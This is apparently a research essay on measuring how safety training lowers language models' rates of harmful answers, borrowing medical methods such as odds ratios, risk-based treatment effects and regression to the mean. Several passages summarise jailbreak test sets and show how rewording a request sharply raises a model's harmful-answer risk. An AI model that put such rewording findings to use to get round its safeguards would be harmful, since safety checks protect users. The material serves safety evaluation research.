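A language model gives each possible next piece of text a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Adding a fixed amount to one score multiplies the odds of that choice by a fixed factor. If the first piece of text settled whether the model refused, and training added 1.6 to the score for refusing on every prompt, the odds of a harmful answer would fall by a factor of five on every prompt, a constant odds ratio of 0.2. The probability of a harmful answer would change little on a prompt where the model almost always complies, because the score for complying would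 still be much higher than the score for refusing.

Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, describe similar behaviour in people. In their model, each student decides whether to renew an application for financial aid by weighing its perceived value against the hassle, and a reminder shifts that balance by the same amount for everyone. The reminder has the largest effect on students who are close to undecided.

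A constant odds ratio is at best an approximation, because safety training is unlikely to shift every prompt by the same amount. A model's first words also don't always determine the outcome, since it can begin to comply and then stop, or refuse and then give the dangerous detail anyway.

If safety training doesn't cover a certain kind of request, and what the model learned doesn't carry over to it, the risk on those prompts stays the same. This happened with Mitigation B's ten worst prompts. If the missed prompts are mostly high-risk, the absolute reduction will rise with baseline risk and then fall, much as it does with a constant odds ratio.

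The average risk after training at each level of baseline risk doesn't always show how the training reduced it. With a constant odds ratio of 0.2, a baseline risk of 90% falls to 64%. Training that cut the risk by 80% on 36% of those prompts and had no effect on the rest would produce the same average. Results for individual prompts would distinguish the two cases. In the first, every prompt would be near 64%, while in the second, about a third would be at 18% and the others would still be at 90%.

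**A mitigation that sometimes backfires.** *A counterexample to the potential outcomes model for causal inference* (2021) divides patients into four types: those who die with or without the drug, those who survive either way, those who die unless they take it, and those who die only if they take it. The last type matters because, according to *Count the living or the dead?* (2023), one condition for a stable risk ratio is that few or no people suffer the outcome only because of the treatment.

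The same article uses vaccines that cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, as an example of a treatment that causes the outcome. The vaccine does this through rare conditions that mostly have no effect without it, so people who were already prone to myocarditis are not affected more than others. The stable quantity is then more likely to be the ratio between the shares of vaccinated and unvaccinated people who escape the outcome.

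A mitigation could both prevent and cause harmful answers. For instance, training a model to explain why a drug is dangerous might lead it to add procedural detail that it would otherwise have left out. If a mitigation prevents a share c of the harmful answers but makes a share h of the harmless ones harmful, then

absolute risk reduction = cp − h(1 − p)

With c at 80% and h at 0.5%, the mitigation increases the risk of every prompt whose baseline risk is below about 0.6%. Such prompts may make up most of a model's traffic, but the extra harm would be easy to miss in an evaluation that uses only difficult prompts.

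### Effect modification or risk magnification?

Statisticians disagree about what to call a benefit that varies with baseline risk only on the absolute scale. The PATH authors call it heterogeneity of treatment effect. *Predictive approaches to heterogeneous treatment effects*, which several of them wrote, argues that when groups differ in risk, the effect must vary between them on some scale. If the relative effect is constant, the absolute effect varies, and the paper treats the absolute scale as the clinically important one.

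The biostatistician Frank Harrell, in *Viewpoints on Heterogeneity of Treatment Effect and Precision Medicine* (2018), calls the same pattern "risk magnification" and thinks the word "heterogeneity" should be kept for variation on a relative scale. He means a scale such as log odds, on which an effect could in principle be the same for everyone. On the absolute scale, as he points out in *Assessing Heterogeneity of Treatment Effect, Estimating Patient-Specific Efficacy* (2019), a treatment can't lower the risk by four percentage points in a patient whose risk was two points. Absolute effects must therefore vary whenever a treatment works and patients differ enough in risk, so we learn nothing about the treatment from finding that they vary.

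Harrell mainly worries that researchers will mistake an arithmetic consequence of higher risk for a discovery about a type of patient. For example, one team might report that older patients benefit more from a treatment, and another that patients with several illnesses do. Both groups may benefit more only because they are at higher risk, and almost anything else that raised the risk would also increase the benefit. The equivalent mistake in AI safety would be to report that training works especially well on prompts about drugs, when the reference model failed on those prompts more often.

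This objection is right about explanations, but the absolute effect is just as useful for decisions. Harrell agrees, and recommends estimating the relative effect from a trial, checking whether it is constant, and combining it with the patient's risk to calculate the absolute benefit. He thinks risk magnification deserves more attention than heterogeneity because it is more practical. Andrew Vickers, who was on the panel behind the PATH Statement, makes a similar distinction in *a counterexample to the potential outcomes model for causal inference*. He notes that some drugs work for one patient and not another because the patients' diseases or genes differ, but the panel focused on baseline risk.

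The two sides differ more in what they assume before seeing the data. Harrell expects relative effects to be roughly constant, and says there has been minimal evidence to the contrary outside tumour genetics. In his best example, the GUSTO-I trial, he allowed the effect of treatment to vary with every recorded characteristic at once, and these interactions accounted for only 0.4% of the model's predictive information. The model without them also scored better on a standard measure that penalises complexity.

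He then plotted the effect for each patient on all three scales. The odds ratios hardly varied, while the absolute and relative reductions varied widely. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because he had deliberately shrunk the interactions towards zero before plotting, which keeps the odds ratios close together.

GUSTO-I is only one trial, though, and relative effects did seem to vary in several of the analyses that Selby and colleagues reviewed. Harrell mentions that David Kent told him of strong examples in which the relative benefit depended on baseline risk, and says he needs to know more about them.

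Harrell favours the odds scale partly because it has fitted a wide variety of clinical studies well. It has no such track record for safety training, and a filter on answers might produce a constant risk ratio instead, so it is too early to assume that either the odds ratio or the risk ratio is normally constant across prompts. A developer who says that a mitigation is "stronger" on high-risk prompts should at least show that the relative reduction is larger there as well as the absolute one. A smaller relative reduction on the highest-risk prompts doesn't prove that the developer neglected them in training, since multiplying the odds of refusal by the same factor on every prompt would have the same result.

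### The cases at highest risk need not gain the most

A third group of researchers would rather predict each person's benefit directly. In *Treatment Heterogeneity for Survival Outcomes*, Xu, Ignatiadis and colleagues (2022) compare a young patient whose only problem is high cholesterol with an older smoker who has high blood pressure but normal cholesterol. The older patient may have a greater risk of heart disease, but the younger one may gain more from a statin, because statins lower cholesterol. Two prompts could differ in the same way if the model failed on one because it didn't recognise the danger and on the other because the request was framed as fiction. Training against the fictional framing would help only with the second prompt, even if the first had the higher baseline risk.

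Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa (2023) argue for this approach in *Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach versus conventional high-risk approach*. They combined data on 10,672 people from SPRINT and ACCORD-BP, two trials that randomly assigned patients to a systolic blood pressure target below 120 or below 140. They then used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that repeatedly divides patients into groups with different treatment effects, to predict how much the lower target would help each person.

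The "high-risk approach", which treats everyone with a blood pressure of at least 130, reduced the three-year risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events by an average of 1.65 percentage points among those treated. The "high-benefit approach", which treats everyone with a predicted benefit above zero, reduced it by 9.36 points. A later review, *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025), reports that the results were similar when the high-risk approach used a cardiovascular risk score instead of blood pressure.

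The size of this difference is hard to believe. About 80% of the participants had a predicted benefit above zero, and the average benefit overall was only 1.6 points. If that 80% really benefited by 9.36 points on average, the lower target must have raised the risk in the other 20% by about 30 points. A harm that large would be extraordinary for a treatment that helped on average. It seems more likely that the model partly learned chance patterns in the data.

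Xu and colleagues also cast doubt on this, because they reanalysed the same two trials and concluded that many of the characteristics reported to change the effect of blood pressure treatment may not change it. *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (2021) sets out a formal test of whether ranking patients by predicted benefit works better than ranking them by predicted risk, which is the comparison that matters here.

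Athey and colleagues provide better evidence that the highest-risk cases may gain little. They studied reminders for community college students in New York, who have to renew their federal financial aid applications each year. In a 2017 experiment, half of 25,167 students were randomly assigned to receive extra texts and emails. The reminders raised the share who applied by the June deadline from 37% to 43%. The researchers used these results to estimate the effect of sending reminders to only half the students, chosen in different ways.

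| Students who get the reminders | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|
| Half at highest risk of missing the deadline | Less than a third |
| Random half | Half |
| Half with the largest benefit predicted by a causal forest | 68% (60% to 77%) |
| Half with the largest benefit predicted from baseline risk and a constant odds ratio | 75% (67% to 84%) |

Texting the students who seemed to need the most help worked less well than texting students chosen at random. Many of them were probably so far from applying that a text message couldn't change their minds, and students who had dropped out responded less than others. Even choosing the students who were already most likely to apply worked well. The best approach was to start with students in the middle of the risk range and leave those at highest risk until last.

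The researchers made each prediction for students whose data were not used to fit the model, so chance patterns are less likely to distort these estimates. However, the confidence intervals for the last two methods overlap, so it is uncertain whether the constant odds ratio is better than the causal forest. In simulations based on the same data, the causal forest performed best once Athey and colleagues made the effects vary three times as much as they had estimated.

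Baseline risk was still useful in this experiment, since the most successful method used nothing else to distinguish between students. It did better because it converted risk into expected benefit with a plausible curve, instead of assuming that the highest risk meant the highest benefit. This conversion is very close to Harrell's procedure.

The right order depends on the treatment and the outcome. Inoue describes two analyses of an experiment in Oregon that gave low-income residents access to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. For blood pressure, the people who gained most had previously spent little or nothing on health care. For depression, older people who already had extensive health problems were most likely to gain. He argues that people with high risk and low expected benefit need a different treatment, and the same would apply to prompts. If more safety training barely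 changes how the model responds to a request it nearly always answers harmfully, a filter may be a better use of effort than more of the same training.

### How complicated should the curve be?

Nobody knows in advance whether the relative effect is constant, so analysts have to decide how freely to let it vary. Rekkas, Rijnbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating individualized treatment effects from randomized controlled trials*, tested the options on simulated trials, where they knew the true benefit for every patient. Their 648 scenarios differed in trial size, treatment strength, the quality of the risk model, the amount of treatment-related harm and how the effect changed with baseline risk.

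They compared three main ways of predicting the absolute benefit. The first assumed a constant odds ratio. The second let the log of the odds ratio change linearly with the risk score, which is the single-interaction regression that Kent and colleagues recommend. The third used a restricted cubic spline, which is a smooth curve.

In the basic scenarios, each trial had 4,250 patients, about 785 of whom had the bad outcome, and the average odds ratio was 0.8. For a patient with a 20% baseline risk, an odds ratio of 0.8 gives an absolute benefit of about 3.3 percentage points. These are the typical errors (root mean squared errors) in the predicted benefit, in percentage points:

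| True pattern | Constant odds ratio | Straight-line interaction | Flexible curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant odds ratio | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Strong straight-line change with risk | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Strong curved change with risk | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

Assuming a constant effect worked best when the effect was constant, but could work very badly otherwise. The straight-line interaction was never far from the best method, even when the true pattern was curved. The flexible curve did slightly better than the straight line when the benefit rose and fell with risk (1.8 points against 1.9), and clearly better in trials with 17,000 patients (1.0 against 1.4). More flexible splines didn't improve the predictions in any scenario.

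Rekkas and colleagues therefore recommend the straight-line interaction for moderate samples, and the flexible curve for large samples or for treatments that may cause substantial harm. In most of their simulated scenarios, the true benefit depended only on baseline risk, apart from a fixed amount of harm. This favours risk-based methods, so the simulations can't show whether predicting benefit from individual characteristics is better.

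In the GUSTO-I trial, all the methods gave similar predictions and the constant odds ratio was adequate. But that trial provides far more information than most analysts have.

Fitting several models and selecting one by a statistical criterion can miss real variation in the effect. In simulated trials where the effect varied strongly with risk, this procedure still selected the constant odds ratio about a quarter of the time, even with 4,250 patients and an unusually good risk model. A safety evaluation that records only a few dozen harmful answers would be much less likely to detect such variation, so finding no interaction there would be weak evidence that the mitigation works equally well at every level of risk.

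## Does a prompt have a baseline risk, and how is it measured?

Every method described so far needs a baseline risk for each case. Doctors have to predict a patient's risk of a heart attack, because they observe only one outcome for each patient. Developers can send the same prompt to a model thousands of times, so they can come much closer to measuring its risk.

### One patient, one outcome

Philosophers disagree about whether a single patient has a risk at all. *On Individual Risk* (2014) distinguishes theories in which probability belongs to groups from those in which it belongs to individuals. A 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons has one risk as a smoker and another as a runner, and nothing settles which group is the right one. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) argues that valid medical models may give the same patient different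 risks because the patient has no single true risk. According to *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022), data can prove that a forecast is wrong about a large group but can't measure one person's probability.

Most of this difficulty disappears for prompts. If a developer holds the model, its settings and the grader fixed, each prompt has a definite chance of producing a harmful answer, which the developer can estimate as precisely as the budget allows.

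The developer can also give the same prompt to both models and measure the reduction in risk for that prompt alone. An ordinary drug trial can't measure the benefit to a single patient, who either takes the drug or doesn't, so it reports only averages over groups. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 answers to one prompt from each model, and 200 of the reference model's answers are harmful, compared with 50 of the mitigated model's. The absolute risk reduction for that prompt is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12 to 18.

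A prompt's measured baseline risk depends on settings such as temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely piece of text. In *The Instability of Safety*, Llama-3.1-8B's answers got different labels across five runs on 5.1% of harmful prompts at a temperature of zero, and on 23.6% at a temperature of one. At zero the model always picks the most likely text, so the runs should agree. They probably differed because of tiny numerical differences in the hardware and an inconsistent grader.

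Risk doesn't always rise with temperature. The share of answers that fully complied was lowest, at 3.0%, at the highest temperature, perhaps because the answers were less coherent. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, about 5.5% of answers still failed at a temperature of zero, so that setting doesn't make a model safe. A baseline risk is therefore useful only if the developer measures it with the settings and standing instructions that users will get.

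### Where prompts differ from patients

A doctor can give a drug only to high-risk patients and spare the others its side effects. Developers rarely have that choice, because safety training changes the model for every prompt. The main exception is a slow or expensive filter, which a developer could run only on prompts with a high predicted risk. Otherwise, risk levels are more useful for deciding what to fix next than for choosing which prompts get the mitigation.

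An evaluation tests only one trained model, even if it uses thousands of prompts. If the developer repeated the training with the examples in a different random order, the new model might behave differently, and adding more prompts to the evaluation wouldn't reveal this. In a drug trial, by contrast, thousands of patients each take the drug, so the results show how it is likely to work in similar patients.

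Differences between models trained with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the order of the training examples and other chance details, can be as large as the effects that developers want to measure. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared pairs of models that had the same safety training but different seeds. Their rates of harmful answers differed by up to 2.3 percentage points, and their rates of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) by up to 8.0 points. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) also found that harmfulness varied among five models that differed only in their seeds, though it studied further training in general rather than safety training.

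*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) deals with this by training each version of a model with five seeds. It calculates the difference between two versions separately for each seed, then forms the confidence interval

mean difference ± 2.776 × s / √5

where s is the standard deviation of the five differences. Thousands of answers go into those differences, but the sample size in the formula is five, because there were five training runs. The multiplier is 2.776 instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough idea of how much runs vary.

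A second run may still fail on much the same prompts. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this with 150 small models. They started with 75 pretrained models, three for each of 25 mixtures of text, and gave each one the same safety training twice, with different seeds. They then measured how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 prompts designed to get around safety training, and correlated these rates between models after correcting for sampling noise.

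| What the two models share | Correlation of failure rates across prompts |
|---|---|
| The same pretrained model, different safety-training seeds | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the pretraining run nor the data | 0.779 |

A developer who repeats the safety training on the same pretrained model can therefore expect almost the same prompts to be the riskiest. The average failure rate is less stable, since the safety-training seed accounted for 19% of its variation among the 150 models. Baseline risks measured on one pretrained model carry over only partly to a newly pretrained one. The largest of these models had a billion parameters, so the figures may differ for the much larger models that most people use.

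The two models in a comparison should also differ only in the mitigation. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares two kinds of safety training at OpenAI using two pairs of models. The models in the first pair differ only in their safety training, while those in the second, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differ in architecture, training data and general ability. Both pairs gave broadly similar results, but only the first pair's results can be attributed to the safety training.

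People who want harmful answers reword their requests when a model starts refusing them. The closest medical parallel is antibiotic resistance, whereas a heart attack does not become harder to treat because a new drug exists. Because people adapt, the prompts that matter most after a release may be ones that nobody had written when the developer measured baseline risk, or ones that were uncommon because simpler requests still worked. A mitigation that removes nearly all the risk from one year's worst prompts may therefore do much less about the worst prompts in later years.

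**Prompts that resemble each other.** Test sets often contain many versions of one request. Among the prompts that Chang and colleagues used, 1,212 came from combining just 300 harmful requests with 91 templates. If a mitigation works on one version it will probably work on the others, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated prompts. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is

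n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of prompts, m is the number of versions of each request and ρ is the correlation between results for versions of the same request. With 7,725 prompts in groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is only about 940.

Trials that randomize whole medical practices, as ALL-IN did, have this problem too, and the same solution. Hu and colleagues tested six models on 600 public prompts and got 3,600 answers, but they calculated their overall confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts, each with all six of its answers.

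These differences limit what one can conclude about other training runs, later models and prompts outside the test set, but they don't undermine the idea that a prompt has a baseline risk.

### Sampling the same prompt many times

Repeated sampling is the most direct way to measure baseline risk: collect many answers from the reference model and count the harmful ones. It's important to report the share of answers that were harmful, and not only whether any were. If each answer to a prompt has a probability q of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in n attempts is

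1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For example, Angell and colleagues eventually got at least one harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B to 74% of their requests. This showed that most of the requests had some risk, but not how much, because a request that gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts counts the same as one that gets a harmful answer half the time.

The main drawback is that low risks take many answers to measure. If a model gives no harmful answers in n attempts, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/n, using the usual 95% limit. Even ten harmful answers in 10,000 give only a rough estimate, since the true risk could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Collecting 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests means generating and grading more than three million answers for every model. High risks take far fewer answers to measure. If a model answers a prompt harmfully half the time, 100 answers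 are enough to estimate the risk to within about ten percentage points.

Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed by using importance sampling, a standard statistical method for studying rare events. It draws samples from a substitute source in which the event is more common, then weights each result to correct for the difference. Suppose one in 10,000 answers from the real model is harmful, compared with one in two from the substitute. If each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely to come from the substitute, it gets a weight of 1/5,000. Half the sampled answers are harmful, so the estimate is 1/2 × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000, which matches the real model's rate.

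In their tests, this method gave about the same estimates as ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They could estimate a risk of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. But the method needs access to the model's internal weights, so outside researchers can't use it on most commercial models. It can also be inaccurate if the real model fails in ways the substitute seldom does. Some of the published estimates are far below one in a million, too low to check by ordinary sampling.

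#### A small change in wording

Low risks depended heavily on the exact wording of the request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to get around the safety training. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated risk was about one in seven million for the original request and about one in 700 for the riskiest rewording. In another, the estimate rose from about one in eight million to 28%.

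These examples compare the original with the worst of 25 versions, so they exaggerate the effect of a typical rewording. But they show that the baseline risk of a prompt can differ greatly from that of the request behind it. If one version in 25 has a risk of 28% and the others have almost none, the average risk of the request is about 1.1%. A developer who tested only the original wording would wrongly put the request in the lowest risk group.

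Developers also want to know about prompts they haven't tested. If a share F of prompts has a risk no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is

1 − Fⁿ

For example, if 1% of prompts exceed the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the next 100 will. Angell and colleagues used the measured risks of 30% of their reworded prompts to make accurate forecasts of this kind for the other 70%. But they split the prompts at random, so different wordings of the same request usually ended up in both groups. The result shows that the method can make forecasts for new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than making them for new kinds of request.

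### What grading errors do to the results

A poor grader makes the estimate of a prompt's risk inaccurate, however many answers a developer collects. In an extreme example, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) collected 100 answers to each of 50 requests and used a grader that looked for common refusal phrases. Every request had at least one answer without such a phrase, so the measured failure rate was 100%, even though an answer without a refusal phrase can still be useless or incoherent.

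Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out the general problem for graders that are themselves language models. In terms of harmful answers, let s be the share of harmful answers that the grader flags, and f the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. If the true risk is p, the measured risk is

f + (s − f)p

Low risks come out too high and high risks too low, so the differences between risk levels shrink. This can distort the very pattern that an analysis by baseline risk is supposed to reveal. Suppose a mitigation halves the risk of every prompt, and the grader flags 90% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones:

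| True baseline risk | True risk with mitigation | Measured baseline risk | Measured risk with mitigation | Measured relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 5.4% | 7% |
| 10% | 5% | 13.5% | 9.3% | 31% |
| 50% | 25% | 47.5% | 26.3% | 45% |

The true relative reduction is 50% in every row. The grader makes the mitigation look almost useless on low-risk prompts and much better on high-risk ones, because most of the "harmful" answers to low-risk prompts are false alarms that no mitigation could remove. The absolute reductions are less distorted, with each 15% too small.

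Lee and colleagues estimate s and f from a sample of answers that people have labelled, then correct the measured risk by subtracting f and dividing by s − f. The correction works well for a good grader, but for a poor one s − f is small, so dividing by it magnifies every other error.

The correction also assumes that the grader has the same error rates on both models' answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes two graders that were both much better at judging one model's answers to biology questions than another's. Using one set of error rates for both models could lead to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better.

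Safety training could easily cause this problem, because it changes the style of a model's answers. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-5 graded prompts well but answers poorly. When it labelled an answer as harmful in some category, it was right 23% of the time, and it found 48% of the harmful labels that people had assigned. Almost half of its errors involved educational or explanatory answers. If a mitigation teaches a model to explain a danger instead of refusing flatly, such a grader may wrongly flag more of the new answers and make the benefit look smaller than it is.

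The errors may also depend on the kind of prompt. Chang and colleagues measured an average failure rate of 52.8% with an automatic grader. After checking a sample by hand, they estimated that the true rate was 27.8%, because the grader had missed many refusals on these deliberately tricky prompts. Ideally, developers would have people label some answers from both models at each level of risk, but this quickly becomes expensive.

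### Difficulty across many models

A developer can also use other models' responses to a prompt to predict how the reference model will handle it. Exam designers have for decades used a similar method, item response theory, which jointly estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from a table of right and wrong answers. Several papers from 2026 treat models as the students, prompts as the questions and safe answers as the correct ones.

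They mostly use a formula with two parameters for each prompt:

P(safe answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's overall level of safety, and b is the difficulty of the prompt. The parameter a, called discrimination, describes how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The predicted risk is one minus this probability. When θ equals b, the risk is 50%. If a is 1.5, the risk is 18% for a model with θ one unit above b, and 82% for a model with θ one unit below b.

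Under this formula, a mitigation that raises a model's θ by d multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by e^(−ad), so the odds ratio would be constant if a were the same for every prompt. But *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that a varied by roughly a factor of ten within each of the eight test sets it studied. If d were 1, the odds ratio would be 0.61 for a prompt whose a is 0.5 and 0.14 for one whose a is 2. These results are a reason to doubt that a mitigation's odds ratio would be constant, although a mitigation might not move a model along the scale that separates existing models.

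The predicted risk is a kind of prognostic score. If the difficulties come from other models, the developer can sort prompts without using the reference model's own answers, much as a doctor might use a risk model built on earlier patients. The results from Chang and colleagues suggest that this could work fairly well. Failure rates correlated at 0.779 even between models that shared neither data nor a pretraining run, although all of those models had the same safety training.

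Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one answer to each prompt from each model, at a temperature of zero. Their probabilities therefore describe how the outcome varies among models with similar levels of safety, whereas repeated sampling measures how it varies among one model's answers.

A prompt's difficulty also depends on the models used to estimate it. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) warn against treating difficulty as a fixed property of the prompt in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. A prompt that most models failed last year may look easy among this year's models. If the grader tends to mislabel answers to a prompt, that prompt will look difficult for every model, and adding more models won't correct the error.

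#### Cheap tests, but not of every prompt

Estimating the difficulties takes a lot of data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 192 models and more than 5,000 prompts. Once the difficulties are known, testing another model takes far fewer prompts, because a program can pick the most informative ones. About ten were enough to estimate a model's full score on several of the test sets, a saving of 97% to 99%. Spagliardi and colleagues reproduced the ranking of models on five of six test sets with savings of at least 80%, although on one of the five, prompts picked at random did equally well.

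These savings apply to scoring and ranking models. They don't help much with measuring the risk of individual prompts, because the program skips most prompts. It is especially likely to skip those that nearly every model answers safely, which would include a prompt that gets an unsafe answer once in 10,000 attempts.

#### Is safety one thing?

A single difficulty for each prompt makes sense only if models differ mainly along one scale of safety, and the evidence is against this. In the data from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, one underlying factor explained 47% of the variation in models' scores across the test sets, while three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse more of the harmless requests that looked harmful, so part of what looks like safety is a general readiness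 to refuse.

The third factor may be less meaningful than its name suggests. It consists mainly of two test sets, the only two of the eight graded by matching text strings, so some of what they have in common could be the grading method.

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed 81 AI models' results on one test set, HarmBench. They hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them. A statistical model with separate scales for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text had a prediction error (log-loss, where lower is better) of 0.258, compared with 0.322 for the best single-scale model. Copyright was the most distinct of the three categories, probably because reproducing a text depends on whether the AI model has memorised it. But using separate scales still gave slightly better predictions after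 the researchers removed the copyright prompts.

They also compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated overall safety. On 13 prompts, one developer's models were significantly more likely to give a safe answer than the other's. When the researchers instead matched the models on estimated safety for each kind of prompt, only one such difference remained. The 13 differences may partly reflect the fact that models from the same developer share training methods and so aren't fully independent examples.

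Spagliardi and colleagues reproduced the overall ranking of models very closely with a single scale, but this is a weaker test because errors on individual prompts can cancel out in a total score. Those errors remain when the aim is to sort the prompts. A developer who uses difficulty as a measure of baseline risk should therefore estimate difficulty separately for different kinds of request.

### Severity ratings by people

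It seems natural to assume that the worst requests are the most likely to get harmful answers. The ratings that Hu and colleagues collected at Microsoft suggest that the connection is weak. These are the results for all 1,250 pairs of prompts and answers:

| Rating of the prompt | Prompts | Harmful answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 396 | 32 | 8.1% |
| Harmful to some degree | 854 | 109 | 12.8% |

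Prompts rated harmful were only about 1.6 times as likely as other prompts to get a harmful answer. The gap between the highest-risk and lowest-risk quarters of patients in a medical trial is usually much larger. The gap between prompts is probably small because safety training has already taught models to refuse obviously harmful requests. Both models tested, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1, had been through such training. The researchers turned off the content filters and gave the models no standing instructions.

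The topic of a prompt predicted whether the answer would be harmful better than whether the prompt itself was harmful. When annotators rated a prompt as harmful for sexual content, 24.9% of the answers were also harmful in that way. For hate, violence and self-harm, the shares ranged from 7.3% to 11.3%.

Hu and colleagues also counted 40 cases in which the answer was more severe than the prompt, and 32 of them began with a prompt rated safe. In one, a neutral sentence about the thumbscrew, an old instrument of torture, led the model to describe how the device crushed people's fingers. The share of safe prompts is high partly because of how escalation is defined. Any harmful answer to a safe prompt counts, but an answer to a harmful prompt counts only if it is more severe than the prompt, which is impossible when the prompt is already at the top of the scale. The comparison of 8.1% with 12.8%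 is a better guide to how well severity predicts failure.

A developer can assign severity ratings before running any tests, because they require no answers from the reference model. But the ratings require trained people and clear rules. Two annotators independently rated 571 of the pairs and settled their disagreements with two more reviewers before one of them rated the rest. Language models can do some of this work, because they are much better at rating prompts than answers. GPT-5 was correct on 82% of the prompts it marked as harmful, and it found 92% of the prompts that people had marked as harmful.

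Severity is still worth recording, because it shows how bad a failure would be. A developer may reasonably care more about a 1% risk that the model gives detailed help with a weapon than about a 30% risk that it is mildly rude.

### Apparent intent and other clues

Developers can also sort prompts by the user's apparent intent, for example by separating plainly malicious requests from those that could have a good or bad purpose. Intent helps in deciding what a good answer would be, but it has no simple relationship with baseline risk. A model may refuse plainly malicious requests almost every time but be much less consistent when the purpose is unclear.

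*The Instability of Safety* offers some indirect evidence for this. Models responded more consistently to harmful prompts that contained obvious warning words such as "bomb" or "kill". They were least consistent on requests involving copyright, where they complied 45.9% of the time, presumably because these requests are less clearly harmful. If this pattern is typical, the highest baseline risks will often be among ambiguous requests rather than the most malicious ones.

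Labelling intent is fairly easy, since a person or a language model only has to read the prompt. But the label is a guess, because a chemist and a poisoner can send exactly the same question. Labelling mistakes mix the groups and make their risks look more alike. Suppose there are equal numbers of ambiguous and plainly malicious requests, with baseline risks of 20% and 2%, and the labeller gets one in five of each wrong. The measured risks will be 16.4% and 5.6%, so a tenfold difference will look about threefold.

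The labeller should also see only the prompt. Someone who has read a harmful answer may decide that the request was malicious, and the groups would then depend partly on the outcomes they are supposed to predict. Similarly, if the same language model labels both the intent and the answers, it may be too quick to call an answer harmful when it has wrongly labelled the request malicious.

A developer could combine several of these clues in one prognostic score, as doctors combine age and diagnoses. *The Instability of Safety* combined simple features, such as the number of words, their average length and the presence of warning words, to predict which prompts would get inconsistent results. Its c-statistic was 0.73, about the same as that of the model for predicting deaths in the ALL-IN trial. This is encouraging, because such crude features capture almost nothing about what the user is asking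 for. But inconsistency isn't the same as risk, since a prompt that always gets a harmful answer is consistent. A score for baseline risk would have to predict the share of harmful answers, and a developer would need repeated samples from many prompts to build it.

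## How can sorting prompts by risk create a false pattern?

After an ordinary evaluation, a developer already has several answers to each prompt from both models. The easiest way to study benefit by baseline risk is to group the prompts by how often the reference model failed in those answers, then compare the two models within each group. But this can make a useless mitigation look very effective on the riskiest prompts.

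### A mitigation that does nothing

Suppose every prompt has a 20% risk under the reference model and the same 20% risk under the new one. The developer collects five answers to each prompt from each model and groups the prompts by the reference model's results. The probability that a prompt gets exactly k harmful answers out of five is

C(5, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁵⁻ᵏ

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from five. The expected results are:

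| Harmful answers from the reference model | Share of prompts | Reference model's rate | New model's rate | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 0% | 20% | 20 points worse |
| One | 41% | 20% | 20% | None |
| Two or more | 26% | 45% | 20% | 25 points better |

The prompts in the last row's high-risk group were no riskier than the others, despite the apparent 56% relative reduction. They were put in that group because the reference model happened to give them more harmful answers than usual, and the developer then used the same answers to measure the reference model's failure rate. The new model's answers weren't used to sort the prompts, so they show the true failure rate of 20%.

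This is regression to the mean, the tendency of cases picked for an extreme measurement to look less extreme when measured again. The developer would get the same result by asking the reference model again.

The average gives no warning, because the false gains and losses cancel and both models correctly score 20% overall. Adding prompts doesn't help either. With 100,000 prompts the false gain would still be 25 points, and its confidence interval would be very narrow. Collecting more answers to each prompt does help, but slowly. If n is the number of answers and p the shared risk, the false gain in the quarter of prompts with the worst results is roughly

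1.27 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

which is about seven points with 50 answers and two points with 500.

### The same mistake with a risk score

Researchers can make a less obvious version of this mistake even if they sort people by a prognostic score. *Endogenous Stratification in Randomized Experiments* (Abadie, Chingos and West, 2013) describes a method that had become popular in social science. Researchers used data from the control group, which hadn't received the treatment, to fit a formula that predicted outcomes from characteristics such as age and education. They then used the formula to predict everyone's outcome without treatment, grouped people by that prediction, and compared treated with untreated people in each group.

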